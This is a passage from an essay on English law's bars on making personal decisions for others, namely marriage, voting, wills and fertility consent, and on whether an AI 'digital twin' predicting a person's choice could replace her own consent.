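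Adoption shows how the law handles an urgent decision that requires a person's own consent. A child may need a new family while the mother is too ill to decide. Nobody may consent for her, but a court may dispense with her consent, as Cardiff University's guide explains. The child goes to the same family either way, but the record shows that the mother was overruled or unable to agree, so the child won't grow up believing that she gave her permission. A perfect prediction that she would have agreed might comfort everyone, but the record would still be correct because she never actually consented.

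It is harder to tell why German law doesn't let people delegate the choices in their wills. A pianist who leaves the choice to her AI twin is competent, knows what she is doing and may trust the twin more than any executor, so the law seems to want the decision to be hers. But she also has good reason to be protected, since she will be dead when the twin chooses and can't object if it chooses badly. English law shows that a will needn't be a personal decision, since a judge can make one for a person who has never thought about it. Whether a will must be a personal decision is partly up to legislators, and they have disagreed.

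Voting fits the idea of a personal decision less well than marriage does. English law lets a person who lacks capacity vote, so Ines can still vote at the polling station, even if she is confused. Her niece can't decide for her, even if she would vote as Ines would have wanted. But the need for protection could also explain this rule, because a niece who voted for both of them could secretly use Ines's ballot as a second vote of her own. The limit on how many people a proxy can represent has the same purpose. A perfectly loyal delegate would remove that danger, and the law already tolerates proxies who choose for themselves because there is no way to detect them. The case for keeping section 29 would then rest on the value of citizens judging for themselves, which a country could weigh against the benefits that Lavi expects from AI delegates.

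### "Would have chosen" in the fertility cases

English judges have come closest in fertility cases to accepting a prediction of what a person would decide in place of that person's own decision. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires people's own written consent before a clinic stores or uses their sperm, eggs or embryos. Relatives may be able to consent to the removal of other tissue, but not of sperm or eggs, according to *Removal of gametes from brain dead man would breach his rights* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2022).

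Lisa Cherkassky discusses the leading case in her note *Y v A Healthcare Trust and the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A 46-year-old man, Z, and his wife had a son and were struggling to conceive a second child. They had an appointment for fertility treatment on 16 July 2018 and needed to sign forms about the use of their sperm and eggs in life and after death. On 5 July, before they had signed, a motorcycle accident left Z with catastrophic brain damage. A week later, Mrs Justice Knowles authorised doctors to retrieve his sperm and another person to sign the forms. She was satisfied that Z "would have chosen" this so that his son might have a brother or sister.

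The order is hard to reconcile with section 27, which rules out consenting for someone else under the 1990 Act. *Consent and the posthumous use of gametes*, by the fertility regulator HFEA, reports that the court considered the 1990 Act's own requirements satisfied. That Act lets someone too ill or injured to sign have another person sign for them, but only at their direction and in their presence. The court used this provision although, as Cherkassky points out, Z was in no state to direct anybody. She also doubts that the order could be in Z's best interests, because only his wife could benefit from it by then.

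The best defence of the order is that Z had already decided. His wife told the court that they had discussed his death and that he wanted her to continue with the treatment if she wished. On this reading, only his signature was missing, and whoever signed for him was passing on his decision. Four years later, Mr Justice Poole refused a similar request from the parents of X, a 22-year-old dying after a stroke. X had talked for years about wanting a child, but there was no direct evidence that he had ever considered having one after his death. The judge thought wanting to be a father one day was different from wanting a child he would never know.

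Both results are what one would expect if the person's own decision is essential, but some of the reasoning suggests it may not be. Poole also noted that he had no evidence of X's values and beliefs from which to infer what X would have decided, as if a good enough inference might have been enough. The High Court went further in the *Jennings* case, also in 2022, when it let a widower use an embryo created with his late wife, although she had never consented in writing to its use after her death. The judge held that she hadn't had a fair opportunity to consent, and that she would have consented if given one.

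A court that reasons like this treats the missing consent as a gap in the evidence, which a reliable digital twin could fill. The twin would be better evidence than some judges have accepted. In *Incapacitous Patients, Assisted Reproductive Technology, and the Importance of Informed Consent*, Cherkassky reports that a New York judge let a dead man's parents have his sperm because he owned a donor card. But a man who is happy to give a stranger his kidney may not want his parents to raise his child.

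Perhaps judges find predictions more acceptable here because a man can become a father without deciding to, but can't become a husband that way. The consent rule protects people's control over their bodies and over whether they have children, and if that is all it does, a perfect twin would weaken the case for it. Cherkassky would disagree, since she regards the choice to have children as part of a person's identity and fears that inferred consent will expose vulnerable patients to exploitation. Poole, in a passage quoted by Mental Health Law Online's *Re X*, similarly warned against routinely authorising collection where there was little or no evidence that the dying person would have consented. A twin would supply such evidence in every case, so courts would have to decide whether "actual consent" means more than an accurate forecast.

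The current guidance offers little help with AI twins of people. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the main Mental Capacity Act Code has not changed since 2007, long before anyone could build such a twin, and that a 2022 draft was never adopted. The exclusions show no sign of disappearing. The Isle of Man Government's *Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2026), written for the island's recent statute, still lists family matters and voting among the decisions that nobody can make for another person.

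### Helping someone to decide

These bars are hardest on people who fall just short of capacity. If Ines can't decide whether to marry, no one can decide for her, so her chance to marry depends on how much she has to understand. Hayden warns that the test can require people to understand things that many other couples never think about. Some people negotiate a detailed prenuptial agreement, while others marry knowing nothing about the law. He adds that a convoluted test may be especially harsh on women, because in some cultures and religions marriage is their only way to have children and a family life.

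If a delegate consented for such a woman, the decision wouldn't be her own, but AI could help her make one. Under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. An explanation in simple language, with pictures or by "any other means" can be enough for her to understand.

In Hayden's judgment, for example, the woman had to understand that an expert witness owes an overriding duty to the court before she could decide whether to see another psychologist. The judge approved a simpler version: "The expert must tell the judge the truth, not pick a side." A chatbot could simplify difficult information in this way and answer the same question as often as she needed. Someone would have to check that it wasn't steering her towards an answer, as they would if a relative were explaining it to her.
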